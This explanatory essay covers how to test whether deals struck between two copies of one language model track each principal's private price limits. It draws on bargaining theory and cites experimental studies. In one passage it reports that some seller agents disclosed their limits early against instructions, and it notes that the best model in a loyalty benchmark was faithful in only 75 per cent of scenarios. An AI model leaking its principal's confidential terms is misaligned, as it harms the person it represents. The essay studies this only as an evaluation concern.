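# Do deals between two copies of one AI model follow what each side's principal wants?

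## What a responsive deal is and how far the price should move

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, can bargain over a purchase in ordinary language. An agent is a running instance of a model that negotiates under the instructions of a person or firm, called its principal. If a buyer and a seller use the same model, two separate instances with no shared memory negotiate with each other. These two agents are a same-model pair, and two agents that run on different models are a mixed-model pair. With a same-model pair, it is hard to know whether a deal reflects what the two principals want or the habits of the model both agents run on.

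Suppose a buyer will pay at most $2,000 for a used motorcycle and the seller needs at least $1,000. These limits are their reservation values, or walk-away prices, written v for the buyer and c for the seller. Any price between c and v leaves both people better off than no sale, so the bargaining range runs from $1,000 to $2,000 (it is called the "zone of possible agreement", or ZOPA, in many papers). The surplus is v − c, here $1,000. At a price p, the seller's surplus share is (p − c)/(v − c), which is one half at $1,500 and four fifths at $1,800. Each principal puts their limit, along with any priorities or deadline, in the private instructions, the part of the prompt that only that principal's agent sees.

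A deal above $2,000 or below $1,000 would violate one party's limit. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) scores such a deal at minus infinity for that party. A failed negotiation scores zero, and any other deal scores the dollars gained, v − p for the buyer and p − c for the seller.

Suppose that the two agents settle on $1,500. Both principals gain $500, and neither agent has broken an instruction. The agents may have reached that price by bargaining from their two limits. Or advertisements in the training data may have put such motorcycles at about $1,500, in which case the agents might have settled there even with quite different limits. A reference price is a list, retail or market price like this one that both agents can see or that the model learned in training. The model default is the deal that a same-model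 pair tends towards for reasons other than the principals' terms. It can come from a remembered market price or from a habit of splitting the difference between two opening offers.

Telling these explanations apart requires changing a limit and rerunning the negotiation. Responsiveness is how much the deal changes when one principal's terms change and all else stays fixed. For prices, it is a slope, the change in price divided by the change in the limit. If the seller's limit rises by $400 and the price rises by $200, the slope is 0.5.

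### Why a plausible deal proves little

In a same-model pair, both agents get their sense of a fair price, their opening habits and their readiness to concede from the same model, so neither has an independent view with which to correct the other. Suppose the seller's agent habitually opens at $2,000 and the buyer's agent at $1,000, and both concede in equal steps. They will meet at $1,500 whenever the principals' limits allow that price, regardless of what those limits are.

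*LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence of such habits. In the study, two separate instances of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra bargained with each other. In several of the printed dialogues, the seller's limit was $1,000 and the buyer's was $1,100. The seller's agent opened at $2,000 in every one of these and typically came down to $1,500 next. The outcomes varied much more, with one pair agreeing on $1,100, another on $1,000, and others breaking off without a deal. Because the limits were the same in all these dialogues, we can't tell from them whether the seller's agent was doubling its own limit or would have opened at $2,000 with any nearby limit.

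A price that stays the same when the agent changes sides is a clearer sign. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), human negotiators opened near the middle of the bargaining range and settled there, at about $230,000. Every LLM buyer opened at the seller's floor of $225,000, and two of the models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, tended toward that price whether they were buying or selling. It is an excellent price for a buyer but the worst a seller could accept, so these two models could hardly have been serving their principals in both roles.

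Prices also move when nobody's terms have changed. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) compares ordinary negotiations between two GPT-4o agents with negotiations in which the researchers told the seller's agent to anchor, or open high to raise the other side's expectations. The agreed price was higher with the anchor. In one apartment sale, where the seller's target was $2,550 and the buyer's $1,530, the anchoring seller opened at $2,750 and settled at $2,450. The researchers then replaced the buyer's agent with o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, so the two agents were no longer copies of one model. With the same buyer's target and opening anchor, o1 got a lower price than GPT-4o in 35 of 50 cases.

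Bergemann and colleagues found that five frontier models differed in the same habits, in a tournament of 15,000 negotiations where most pairs were of different models. The agents that opened far from their own limit and conceded gradually got the largest shares of the surplus. Two copies of one model don't differ from each other in these habits, which removes one of the usual reasons for a lopsided price. One would then expect an even split from two equally skilled agents, whether they took careful account of both limits or ignored them.

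An opening offer can reflect the principal's terms as well as the model's habit. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) covers bargaining over quantities and payments in a supply chain, including negotiations between two copies of Gemini-3-Pro. Buyers' opening offers differed by buyer type, high or low. In the 1,080 negotiations that a buyer opened, the correlation between the first payment offered and the final payment was 0.687 for high-type buyers and 0.628 for low-type buyers. For quantities, the correlations were 0.349 and 0.310. Opening offers therefore predict deals, fairly strongly for payments. But the correlations would look much the same if the offers came from habit, so the private terms have to be changed to find out whether the offers reflect those terms or habit.

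### The Nash price

How much should the price change? The usual starting point is the Nash bargaining solution, after the mathematician John Nash, which Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, describe as the leading solution concept for bargaining. It selects the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over what they would have without agreement. For a single price, where no deal means no gain for either side, the product is

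(v − p)(p − c).

Its derivative with respect to p is v + c − 2p, which is zero at

p = (v + c)/2.

Each extra dollar on either limit therefore raises the price by 50 cents. If the seller's limit rises from $1,000 to $1,400 while the buyer's stays at $2,000, the price should rise from $1,500 to $1,700.

In this example, the seller's share of the surplus stays at one half, although each party's gain shrinks from $500 to $300. If the price had stayed at $1,500, the seller's share would have fallen to one sixth. A constant share across many different limits is therefore a sign of a responsive price.

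Nash's formula doesn't model the offers and counteroffers that the agents exchange. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) connects the two through two games in which the parties take turns making offers. In one, both parties lose by delay, and in the other, the talks may break down after a refusal. As the loss from delay or the risk of breakdown becomes negligible, the outcome of each game approaches a Nash solution, provided that one chooses the right disagreement payoffs.

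The parties may also have unequal bargaining power, for instance because one of them is more impatient, as in Ariel Rubinstein's model of alternating offers. If the seller gets a share α of the surplus, the price is

p = αv + (1 − α)c.

With α = 0.7, raising the buyer's limit by $1 raises the price by 70 cents, and raising the seller's limit by $1 raises it by 30 cents. The two slopes always add up to one, so raising both limits by $100 should raise the price by $100 whatever α is, which makes a convenient check when α is unknown. Two instances of one model ought to be equally skilled, which is some reason to expect α to be near one half, though going first or playing the seller may still bring an advantage.

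A larger slope is not always better. A seller's agent that always sells at its principal's limit, c, is perfectly responsive to that limit, because the price moves dollar for dollar with c, but it earns the principal nothing. Deng and colleagues noticed in early runs that their agents sometimes treated the minimum acceptable price as a target, and they rewrote the instructions to stop this.

People fall short of the Nash slope too. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) had human subjects divide a sum of money and varied what each would get if the talks failed. Both sides knew all the figures. The subjects responded only about half as much as theory predicts, both to their own fallback and to their opponent's. In the motorcycle example, the price would move about 25 cents for each dollar change in one side's fallback. An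 agent pair with a slope of 0.25 would be about as responsive as people in a laboratory, which is a reason to report a human comparison next to the theoretical one.

A price close to the midpoint does not by itself show that a deal is responsive. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested five models, pairing each with a copy of itself to trade ten cheap groceries. They drew new price limits for each trial. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit fell between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00. When both agents knew both limits, each model's mean price differed from the Nash price by at most 7 per cent of the surplus.

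A pair that agreed on $2.10 every time, whatever the limits, would never violate one, because $2.10 always lies between them. Its price would be above the midpoint as often as below it, and by equal amounts, so its average deviation would be zero. The same is possible for all ten groceries, because their limits all meet in the middle like this. In the study, prices did shift by up to a fifth of the surplus when the researchers hid one party's limit from the other, so the agents were evidently not repeating a single figure. Contrary to theory, the shifts favoured the party that knew less. Measuring how closely prices followed the limits would require a slope, because a mean deviation doesn't show this.

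### Hidden limits and missed deals

The midpoint formula assumes each side knows the other's limit, but private instructions are meant to keep it hidden. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analyzed a simple game with hidden limits in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). The buyer and the seller each submit one sealed offer. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the price halfway between the two offers. Otherwise there is no deal. In equilibrium, each party's offer rises with its own limit and also depends on its beliefs about the other's limit.

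Let both limits be independent and uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, so that every value in it is equally likely, and let both parties know this. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, give the offer rules for this case:

- the seller asks s = (2/3)c + 1/4
- the buyer bids b = (2/3)v + 1/12

Neither rule is honest. A seller with c = 0 asks for 1/4, and a buyer with v = 1 bids only 3/4. The seller's rule comes from weighing two effects of a slightly higher ask. If the buyer follows the bidding rule, bids are spread evenly between 1/12 and 3/4. A small increase in s raises the price by half as much in every case where the bid still exceeds s, and there are (3/4 − s) such cases, up to a constant. It also loses the sales in which the bid was only just high enough, each worth s − c. The best ask balances the two:

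(3/4 − s)/2 = s − c,

which gives s = (2/3)c + 1/4. The same reasoning from the buyer's side gives the bidding rule, so neither party can do better by departing from its own.

The price is halfway between the offers. Adding the rules gives (2/3)(v + c) + 1/3, and half of that is

p = (v + c)/3 + 1/6.

They trade only if b is at least s. This requires (2/3)(v − c) to be at least 1/6, so v − c must be at least 1/4. Raising either limit by a dollar now raises the price by 33 cents instead of 50.

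For example, suppose both people believe limits for such motorcycles lie anywhere from $0 to $3,000. If the seller's limit is $1,000 and the buyer's is $2,000, the seller asks $1,417, the buyer bids $1,583, and they trade at $1,500, which is the Nash price. If the seller's limit is $1,200 instead, the ask rises to $1,550 and the price to $1,567, while the Nash price would be $1,600. If the seller's limit is $1,400, the ask is $1,683, which is more than the buyer's bid, so the sale falls through even though there was $600 to share.

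The term 1/6 in the price formula deserves a closer look. It is one third of 1/2, the middle of the range in which both parties expect limits to lie. In dollars, with m for that middle value, the formula becomes

p = (v + c + m)/3.

So a shared belief about the market gets a third of the weight. Two agents that bargain entirely in their principals' interest can therefore still be pulled somewhat towards a reference price if neither knows the other's limit. In most tests with language models, the agents aren't told what range to expect, so m is whatever the model assumes from its training. A slope of one third with a pull towards the model's idea of a normal price would fit this benchmark, but a slope near zero would not.

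The figure of one third is only a rough guide, because it assumes uniform beliefs and a single round of sealed offers, and the game has other equilibria. Agents that chat for ten rounds can learn about each other's limits, which might bring the slope closer to 0.5.

The missed sale at $1,400 is more general. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can avoid such losses under the following conditions:

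- each party knows its own limit but not the other's, and the two limits are independent
- every value in each party's range is possible, and the two ranges overlap
- both parties are risk neutral, and each can refuse to take part if it expects to lose
- nobody from outside pays them to agree.

No procedure can then bring about every sale in which v exceeds c if the parties act in their own interest. A seller with a low limit can always pretend to have a higher one. To remove that temptation, the procedure would have to pay such sellers, and buyers with high limits, more than the trade brings in. In the uniform case the shortfall is 1/6, or $500 per negotiation on the motorcycle's scale of $0 to $3,000.

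In the uniform case, no procedure has higher expected total gains than Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium. Even so, only 9/16 of the worthwhile sales take place, about 56 per cent. The missed sales are those with the least to gain, so the equilibrium still achieves 27/32 of the possible gains, about 84 per cent.

A tester should therefore not count every missed deal as a malfunction. When limits are hidden and their possible ranges overlap, a pair that sometimes walks away when the buyer's limit is only slightly above the seller's may be doing what two self-interested principals would want. A very high deal rate does need explaining. Deng and colleagues report that their same-model pairs, whose agents knew nothing of the other side's limit, closed 91.8 per cent of the sales in which the buyer's limit exceeded the seller's, but they caution that their setting does not match the theory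 closely. Agents can close more deals than the theory allows by being more candid than their principals would like, and in *LLM Rationalis?* several of the sellers' agents did disclose their limits early, against instructions.

The theorem's conditions matter because testers often break them without saying so. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's limit is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, with nothing in between. The rule "sell at 2 if both are willing" then produces every worthwhile sale, and neither party has a reason to lie. A test with one high and one low limit per side may be such a case, and a pair that always used the same price would then lose no deals. The grocery sales in *Used Car Salesbots?* are similar. The buyer's limit is never below the seller's, so a sale is always worthwhile and the theorem can't explain a missed one. The agents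 reached a deal in at least 97.5 per cent of trials under every condition.

### When the limit is another offer

Up to this point, c has been what the motorcycle is worth to the seller, or what it costs her to supply it. But a walk-away price can also come from another buyer's offer. Suppose the motorcycle is worth $1,000 to her, as at the start, and a dealer has offered her $1,400. She will now refuse anything less, so her reservation value is $1,400 by the ordinary definition. The Nash formula then gives a price of $1,700.

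Economists have a good argument that the price should stay at $1,500, which the two would have agreed on without the dealer. The seller can threaten to go to the dealer unless the buyer pays more, but the buyer can safely ignore the threat because the dealer would pay her only $1,400. If the dealer offers $1,600 instead, the threat is credible, and the buyer has to match that offer but has no reason to exceed it. So the price is either $1,500 or the dealer's offer, whichever is greater. Its slope in the dealer's offer is zero below $1,500 and one above it, never one half.

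This is the outside-option result of Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton. In the version that Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein set out, two equally patient parties take turns making offers, and either can leave after refusing one. An alternative affects the deal only if it is worth more than δ/(1 + δ) of the surplus, where δ, a number just below 1, measures the parties' patience. For patient parties this threshold is close to one half. The dealer's $1,400 gives the seller a gain of $400, which is only 0.4 of the $1,000 surplus, so it does not affect the deal.

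*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the argument against the common practice of treating an outside option as the disagreement payoff in Nash's formula. The strategic prediction, that the option is irrelevant unless a bargainer would otherwise take it, did well.

The result depends on how talks can end. In the case just described, a party can choose to leave. But an outside event may also cut the talks short. If the risk of such a breakdown is the main reason to agree, the payoff after it belongs in the Nash formula. Suppose that the test software ends the negotiation with a small probability after each refusal and then sells the motorcycle to the dealer. The expected price is then $1,700 after all. When a party can leave also matters. According to the survey by Binmore and colleagues, Shaked found that the prediction is no longer unique when a party can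 walk out right after the other side refuses its offer, as one can by hanging up a telephone, so "This is my final offer" may or may not be a credible threat.

The price is harder to predict if the seller still has to bargain for her alternative. Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller who places no value on the good herself and negotiates with two buyers, one at a time. One buyer values the good at h and the other at a lower figure, l. The outside-option principle predicts a price of h/2 or l, whichever is greater, and patient parties do reach this price if they ignore earlier refusals. If they can react to past refusals, any price from h/2 to h can be an equilibrium. For example, the price can fall below l when the seller almost always goes back to the buyer who has just turned her down, because the two buyers then hardly compete.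 Abreu and Manea recover the usual prediction by ruling out such extreme behaviour. The simplest remedy for a tester is to give the seller a firm offer of a stated amount, rather than just telling her that someone else is interested.

The table shows each benchmark's price as the figure in the seller's instructions rises. The buyer values the motorcycle at $2,000 throughout, and the sealed offers are based on the belief that limits lie between $0 and $3,000.

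| Figure in the seller's instructions | A cost, both limits known (Nash) | A cost, limits hidden (sealed offers) | A dealer's offer, motorcycle worth $1,000 to the seller | A habit of agreeing on $1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| $1,200 | $1,600 | $1,567 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| $1,400 | $1,700 | no deal | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| $1,700 | $1,850 | no deal | $1,700 | no deal, or a limit violation |

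A flat price can therefore be correct. When the dealer offers $1,400 or less, agents that understand the offer settle on the same $1,500 as agents that choose that price out of habit. Their prices differ only when the offer exceeds what the parties would have agreed on anyway, so a test of alternative offers needs to include some above that price.

Published tests are not always clear about which kind of limit they use. Miceli-Barone and colleagues introduce theirs with a buyer who can get a bag of rice on the open market for $2.00 and a seller who can sell it there for $1.00, and they give $1.50 as the Nash solution. Taken literally, these market prices are alternative offers. If the rice is worth $3.00 to the buyer and costs the seller $0.60, the outside-option result gives $1.80, and small changes in either market price should not change the agreed price. In their experiments, however,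 the buyer earns v − p from a deal and nothing without one, so the limit is a value. Deng and colleagues told the seller's agent its "minimum acceptable price" without giving a reason for it. An agent could reasonably read that as a cost or as another buyer's offer, and the right response to a change in it depends on which it is.

One sentence in the seller's agent's private instructions is enough to settle this. It can state that the motorcycle is worth $1,400 to its owner, that supplying it costs $1,400, or that a dealer has made a firm offer of $1,400. If there is a dealer's offer, the instructions also have to state what the motorcycle is worth to the seller if she keeps it, because that figure is needed to work out what price the theory predicts without the offer.

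## Designing an experiment that varies each side's private instructions

That sentence goes into one of two prompts, which should differ only in the role and the private terms. Otherwise, a lopsided price may come from the wording. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, when neither agent knew the other's limit, only the buyer's prompt had a rule against bidding more than the seller had already asked or less than the seller had already rejected, though they call the buyer's prompt symmetric to the seller's.

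Deng and colleagues also compare two versions of the seller's prompt that differ only in whether they state the buyer's limit. In both cases the agents were in a hurry, the bargaining range was wide, and the seller's agent moved first. The seller's agent got about 78 per cent of the surplus when both agents knew both limits, but its share fell to about half when it didn't know the buyer's limit. Deng and colleagues can therefore reasonably attribute the drop to the buyer's better information.

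The tester also has to decide whether to include advice on tactics. Bergemann and colleagues told all their agents to open aggressively and to make smaller and smaller concessions. Such advice favours neither side if both prompts contain it, but the price then depends on the advice as well as on the model. A tester who wants to measure the model's default should leave it out.

Each side's private terms should reduce to one figure, though real instructions are messier. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), a benchmark of agents' loyalty to their principals, includes a briefing from the owner of a 2019 Honda Civic. The owner asks $15,000 and will accept no less than $12,000, but would be very disappointed to sell that low, and wants the agent to end the conversation if the buyer offers less than $11,500. If a tester raises the minimum to $13,000 and raises the asking price too, the experiment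 changes both a limit and an opening offer, and the slope mixes their effects.

A description in words changes even more. In Alavi and Nozari's *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), a buyer's agent shopped for headphones at six budget levels from $50 to $500. The agent had either a secret dollar budget or only a description of the customer, such as a consultant who travels a lot. Another agent then read each conversation and guessed the most the customer would pay. The guess rose by $1.00 for each extra dollar of intended budget with descriptions, but by only $0.21 with secret budgets. The study varied only the buyer's side, and it measured what could be inferred from the conversation rather than the price. Still, the result is a good reason to use figures, because replacing $200 with $300 changes only the limit, while replacing a student with a consultant also changes what the agent asks about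 and how it shops.

### One limit at a time, then both

The simplest experiment holds the buyer's limit at $2,000 and raises the seller's from $1,000 to $1,400. This measures how much the price changes with the seller's limit, but not whether the buyer's limit affects it. If the two copies always settle $500 above the seller's limit, for example, the price rises dollar for dollar with that limit, but the buyer's principal has no influence on the price. The tester can detect this only by holding the seller's limit fixed and changing the buyer's.

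Raising both sides' limits by the same amount doesn't show whether the pair splits the surplus or follows the seller alone, because the price rises equally in either case.

Many studies change the private terms on one side only. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the buyer privately knows whether demand will be high or low, while the seller's production cost is always 30 per unit, so the study can show how deals respond to the buyer's private information but not to the seller's cost. Its main experiment on patience starts with two equally patient agents and makes only one of them less patient at a time. This shows how each side's impatience affects the deal when the other side is patient, but not whether the effect is the same when the other side is impatient.

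Two values per limit are too few, because a pair that settles on a habitual price can still match the slope the Nash formula predicts. For example, a pair might agree on $1,500 by habit and depart from it only as far as a limit requires. If the buyer's limit is $2,400, this pair settles on $1,500 when the seller's limit is $1,000 and on $2,000 when the seller's limit is $2,000. The price rises by $500 when the seller's limit rises by $1,000, so the slope is 0.5, the same as the Nash formula's. Testing a third seller's limit of $1,500 would reveal the habit, because the pair would still settle on $1,500 while the Nash price is $1,950.

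A full grid combines every value of one limit with every value of the other, as in Deng and colleagues' ten-by-ten design. It shows how much the price changes with each limit and whether the effect of one limit depends on the other. For the pair that habitually settles on $1,500, the price would stay flat in the middle of the grid and change steeply at the edges, where a limit rules out $1,500.

In some cells, the buyer's limit should be below the seller's. No price then suits both principals, so every deal violates at least one side's limit. Bergemann and colleagues included 200 such listings among their 600. These cells identify agents that accept a bad price rather than end without a deal.

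### Running the pair without limits

To see the model's default price directly, the tester removes both limits and lets the two agents bargain over the same motorcycle. If the price in this control is near $1,500, and prices in the grid stay near it whatever the limits are, the limits have little influence.

This kind of control would also show why Deng and colleagues' seller's agent opened at $2,000 whenever its limit was $1,000. Their prompts call the good "an item" and mention no market price. If the agent still opened at $2,000 without a limit, it would be following a habit. If it opened at a different price, it was probably working from its limit in the original experiment.

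An agent without a limit may invent one. To prevent this, Alavi and Nozari told their agent that the customer had given no budget and that it should not fabricate one. A similar instruction would suit both agents here. The tester can also remove one limit and keep the other. If removing the buyer's limit barely changes the price, the agents were not making much use of it.

It is best to run this control before choosing the grid, because if every cell's midpoint were close to the default, the habit and the Nash formula would predict nearly the same prices. The grid should include midpoints well above and well below the default, and a few cells where a limit rules the default out.

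The control shows what price the agents settle on by default, but not how much that default affects deals once they have limits. Without limits, agents may rely on a remembered price only because they have nothing else to base an offer on.

### Changing the reference price

The default may come from a remembered market price, and the way to check is to change the reference price while the limits stay the same. Three versions of the good are useful:

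- a familiar good, such as a used motorcycle, whose price the model has probably seen
- an invented good, with a made-up name and purpose, for which no price exists
- the familiar good with every dollar figure multiplied by the same number.

If prices follow the limits for the invented good but not for the motorcycle, the likely cause is a motorcycle price the model learned in training. If prices don't change with the limits for either good, the cause is more likely a bargaining habit.

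Rescaling both limits helps to distinguish a pair that splits the surplus from one that repeats a remembered price. Multiplying limits of $1,000 and $2,000 by 0.87 gives $870 and $1,740. A pair that splits the surplus should now settle on $1,305, while a pair that remembers $1,500 can stay there, because it is still within the range. The midpoint is also no longer a round number, so a pair that favors round figures should settle on a nearby one, such as $1,300.

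The limits must not depend on the reference price. Bergemann and colleagues gave both agents a tool that looks up an item's historical high and low prices. They drew the seller's limit from between 60 and 90 per cent of the historical low, and based the buyer's limit on the same price history. Expensive items therefore had both high limits and high market prices. Two agents that looked up the market price and ignored their limits would still have agreed on higher prices for those items, so prices would have risen with the limits across the listings. This doesn't spoil a comparison between models, which was the tournament's purpose, but estimating the slope of price against limits requires different limits for the same item.

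A visible list price can matter about as much as a limit. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025) compared camera sales in which the seller first asked $550 or $520. The higher asking price raised the average deal price by $12.50 when Gemini 1.5 Pro was the buyer, $14.80 for Gemini 1.0 Pro and $5.40 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. That is an increase of $0.42, $0.49 and $0.18 for each extra dollar asked, although neither side's limit had changed. Some of this may be reasonable, since a buyer who doesn't know the seller's limit can learn something from the asking price. The results are grouped only by the buyer's model, so they don't isolate same-model pairs. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, reports the same figures and is not independent confirmation.

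A price in a prompt is only a reference if it affects neither party's gain from the deal. One part of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* doubles the retail price from 60 to 120. That price is more than a reference, because the buyer resells the goods at it. The change triples the margin over the seller's cost from 30 to 90 per unit, so the agreed payment ought to rise.

### Roles and first offers

An agent may do well because it is the seller, because it speaks first or because its principal has the better terms. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), the final price rose with the opening offer (rank correlation 0.716), and both agents tended to propose the average of the last two offers. The buyer did better in the standard version of the game, with prices below the midpoint. But the seller always spoke first, so the buyer's advantage could come from its role or from speaking second.

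Having each side open in half the runs separates the effect of opening from the effect of being the seller. Suppose the seller's share is 0.60 when the seller opens and 0.44 when the buyer does. The average is 0.52, so being the seller adds 0.02 to an even split. Opening adds half the difference between the two shares, or 0.08.

The effect of making the first offer may vary by model. Oh and colleagues also let the buyer open and report a lower average price. In their figures, the average was lower for two of the three buyers, but for Gemini 1.5 Flash it was $485.60, higher than in either version where the seller opened.

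Swapping the roles of two copies of one model changes nothing, so the tester can swap their terms instead by reflecting both limits about a central price. If the centre is $1,500, a seller's limit of $800 becomes a buyer's limit of $2,200, because both are $700 from the centre. Likewise, a buyer's limit of $1,400 becomes a seller's limit of $1,600. Each role now has the terms that the other had before. If neither role has an advantage, the old and new prices should add up to $3,000, as the Nash prices of $1,100 and $1,900 do.

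### What each agent may see

The tester next decides what each agent knows about the other's limit. If both agents know both limits, the benchmark is the Nash slope of 0.5, but that benchmark is less certain when the limits are private. Telling both agents the range of possible limits removes some of that uncertainty. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* does this for its two buyer types, which the seller's agent knows are equally likely. The tester can also tell only one agent both limits to see whether it can use the knowledge.

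Many experiments ask an agent to reason before each message, and this reasoning must be hidden from the other side because it often contains the agent's limit. Deng and colleagues' agents had to start every reply by writing their limit in parentheses, and the software deleted this text before passing the message on. If an agent left out a bracket, the other side could see the limit. Bergemann and colleagues put the reasoning in a separate block, which is safer. Each agent's conversation history should contain its own reasoning but only the other side's messages and offers.

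If the agents' private limits leak to each other, the pair can split the surplus exactly, and the tester would mistake them for skilful bargainers. Searching the messages for the limits catches open disclosure. To check for hints, the tester can use Alavi and Nozari's method, in which another agent reads the messages between the two and guesses both limits.

### Free text or structured offers

Ordinary text doesn't always make clear what counts as an offer. "These usually go for $1,600" could be a proposal or a remark about the market. Bergemann and colleagues solved this with tool calls, which are commands that the software can read without interpreting the prose. An agent makes, accepts or rejects an offer with one command and sends a message with another, so it can still try to persuade the other side.

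Another solution is to have a model read the conversation and extract the deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* used GPT-4o-mini for this and used a model from another company to check 300 negotiations. The two models always agreed on whether there was a deal, and they disagreed on the payment in one of 276 deals. A wider search found four contracts in which an agent had put a price per unit where the total belonged. Extraction can work well, but such an error changes the price many times over, and a few could distort a slope.

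Removing conversation can change how the two sides split the surplus. When the same study repeated its same-model negotiations with only numerical offers, the buyer's share rose from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent for GPT-5-mini, but the change favoured the seller for the two stronger Gemini models. A test without conversation therefore measures somewhat different behaviour, so the format should match the intended use. A smaller batch with only offers can show how much the conversation contributes.

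The record of each run should include every offer, the final price and who ended the talks, because an agent's own assessment of the deal is a poor substitute for these facts. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, GPT-4o buyers reported greater satisfaction in 32 of 50 cases in which the seller's agent, also GPT-4o, had opened high, even though the agreed price was higher in that condition.

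### Repeating each cell

Two runs with identical prompts can end at different prices because a model's word choice is partly random. A setting called temperature controls how random it is. Each run should be a new conversation with no memory of earlier ones. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* used a temperature of 1.0 and ran each condition 15 times per model. Deng and colleagues ran each cell of their grid ten times, and Alavi and Nozari ran 60 trials per cell.

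At a temperature of zero, repeated runs give nearly the same result, so they add little information. The tester would have to vary the scenario instead.

An odd phrase in the prompt can skew the results however many times the experiment is repeated, because every run contains it. Alavi and Nozari addressed this in an extension with three customer descriptions per budget level and two versions of the prompt. The slope stayed at 1.00, but the 95 per cent interval widened from 0.96–1.05 to 0.93–1.09. Spreading two or three paraphrases of each prompt evenly over the runs is a simple precaution.

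### A scripted counterpart

When changing one side's private instructions doesn't change the price that two copies of a model agree on, either agent could be responsible. For example, the seller's agent may ignore its own limit, or it may ask for more and then give in to the buyer's agent. The tester can isolate one agent's behaviour by replacing the other agent with a script whose behaviour is known.

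Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a test, TERMS-Bench, in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*. Its scripted negotiator has a hidden price limit, a degree of urgency and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. It never accepts a price beyond its limit. Within the limit, it is more likely to accept if the offer is good, its urgency is high or the deadline is near. If it does not accept, it moves some fraction of the way from its last offer towards its limit, with a little random noise. For example, a scripted seller with a limit of $1,000, a last offer of $1,800 and a fraction of 0.2 would ask about $1,640 next. GPT-5.2 puts these decisions into words but does not make them.

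Zhang and colleagues ran 13 models through the same 1,800 negotiations, balanced by role and by who opens. Every model except GPT-4o-mini closed more than 93 per cent of the feasible deals. Their shares of the surplus differed far more. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9 per cent and got 52 per cent of the surplus on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3 per cent and got 69 per cent. A crude rule that gave up 30 per cent of its remaining room at every offer also closed 99.9 per cent, but got only 39 per cent of the surplus.

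All 13 models also did worse when the script's messages gave honest clues to its stance than when they gave hardly any. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to agents conceding too much to a warm tone and reacting badly to pressure. So an agent may interpret its own limit sensibly and still negotiate badly because of the tone of the other side's messages.

A second version of the test, run on 11 models, used goods and price histories from Amazon. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two versions, but the stronger models tended to gain and the weaker ones to lose. This version shows the agents a product and its market range, but it also greatly narrows the bargaining range relative to the permitted prices. It therefore can't isolate the effect of the reference price, which would require the same limits with and without the product's name.

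TERMS-Bench compares models and does not report how prices respond to an agent's own limit, but its method is easy to adapt to measure this. The tester keeps the scripted opponent's limit and random draws fixed, changes the agent's limit and compares the prices. If a seller's agent gets $40 more from a scripted buyer for each $100 added to its limit, but nothing more from a copy of itself, the agent is responding to its limit and the problem arises when the two copies negotiate. Using a scripted seller tests the buyer's agent in the same way.

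### Mixed-model pairs

To test whether a pattern comes from both sides sharing a model, the tester needs a second language model, because a script doesn't bargain like one. The test then uses four pairings: each model with itself, and each model selling to the other. If prices stay flat as the limits change in both same-model pairs but follow the limits in both mixed pairs, the shared model is the likely cause. If prices are flat wherever the first model sells, the cause is that model's behavior as a seller.

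The experiment needs both mixed pairings, so that each model sells in one and buys in the other. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, reversing which company's model sold and which bought changed the division of the surplus by 7 to 18 percentage points. Replacing only one agent can also mislead. When o1 replaced a GPT-4o buyer in the anchoring study, prices fell in most cases, but o1 was both a different model from the seller and a stronger reasoner, and either difference could explain the lower prices. Testing two o1 agents together would have helped to separate these explanations.

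Oh and colleagues (2025) compared negotiating partners by model series. Their benchmark, BargainArena, covers several kinds of market, with ten negotiations for each pairing and condition. Models mostly closed more deals with partners from their own series. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in every market compared, and GPT-4o did so in four out of five; GPT-4o-mini was the exception. Oh and colleagues suggest that similar design or training may lead to compatible negotiating styles. But the result mixes same-model pairs with mixed-model ones, because GPT-4o bargaining with GPT-3.5 Turbo counts as a pair within the GPT series.

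A pair of agents can close more deals without its prices responding more to the principals' limits. Two agents that share a habit of agreeing on $1,500 will close every sale in which both limits allow that price, while a pair that guards its limits closely will sometimes miss a sale. The first pair will have the higher deal rate, even though its price doesn't change with the limits (a slope of zero).

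Deal rates may still partly reflect general competence. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) scores agents on whether they represent a user faithfully, which includes respecting the user's limit, secrets and right to approve a deal. Across 17 models, those with higher deal rates also tended to be more faithful (rank correlation 0.90), because the weaker models failed at both. But the best model was faithful in only 75 per cent of scenarios, and the paper warns against treating an agreement as proof of faithfulness.

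### A complete small design

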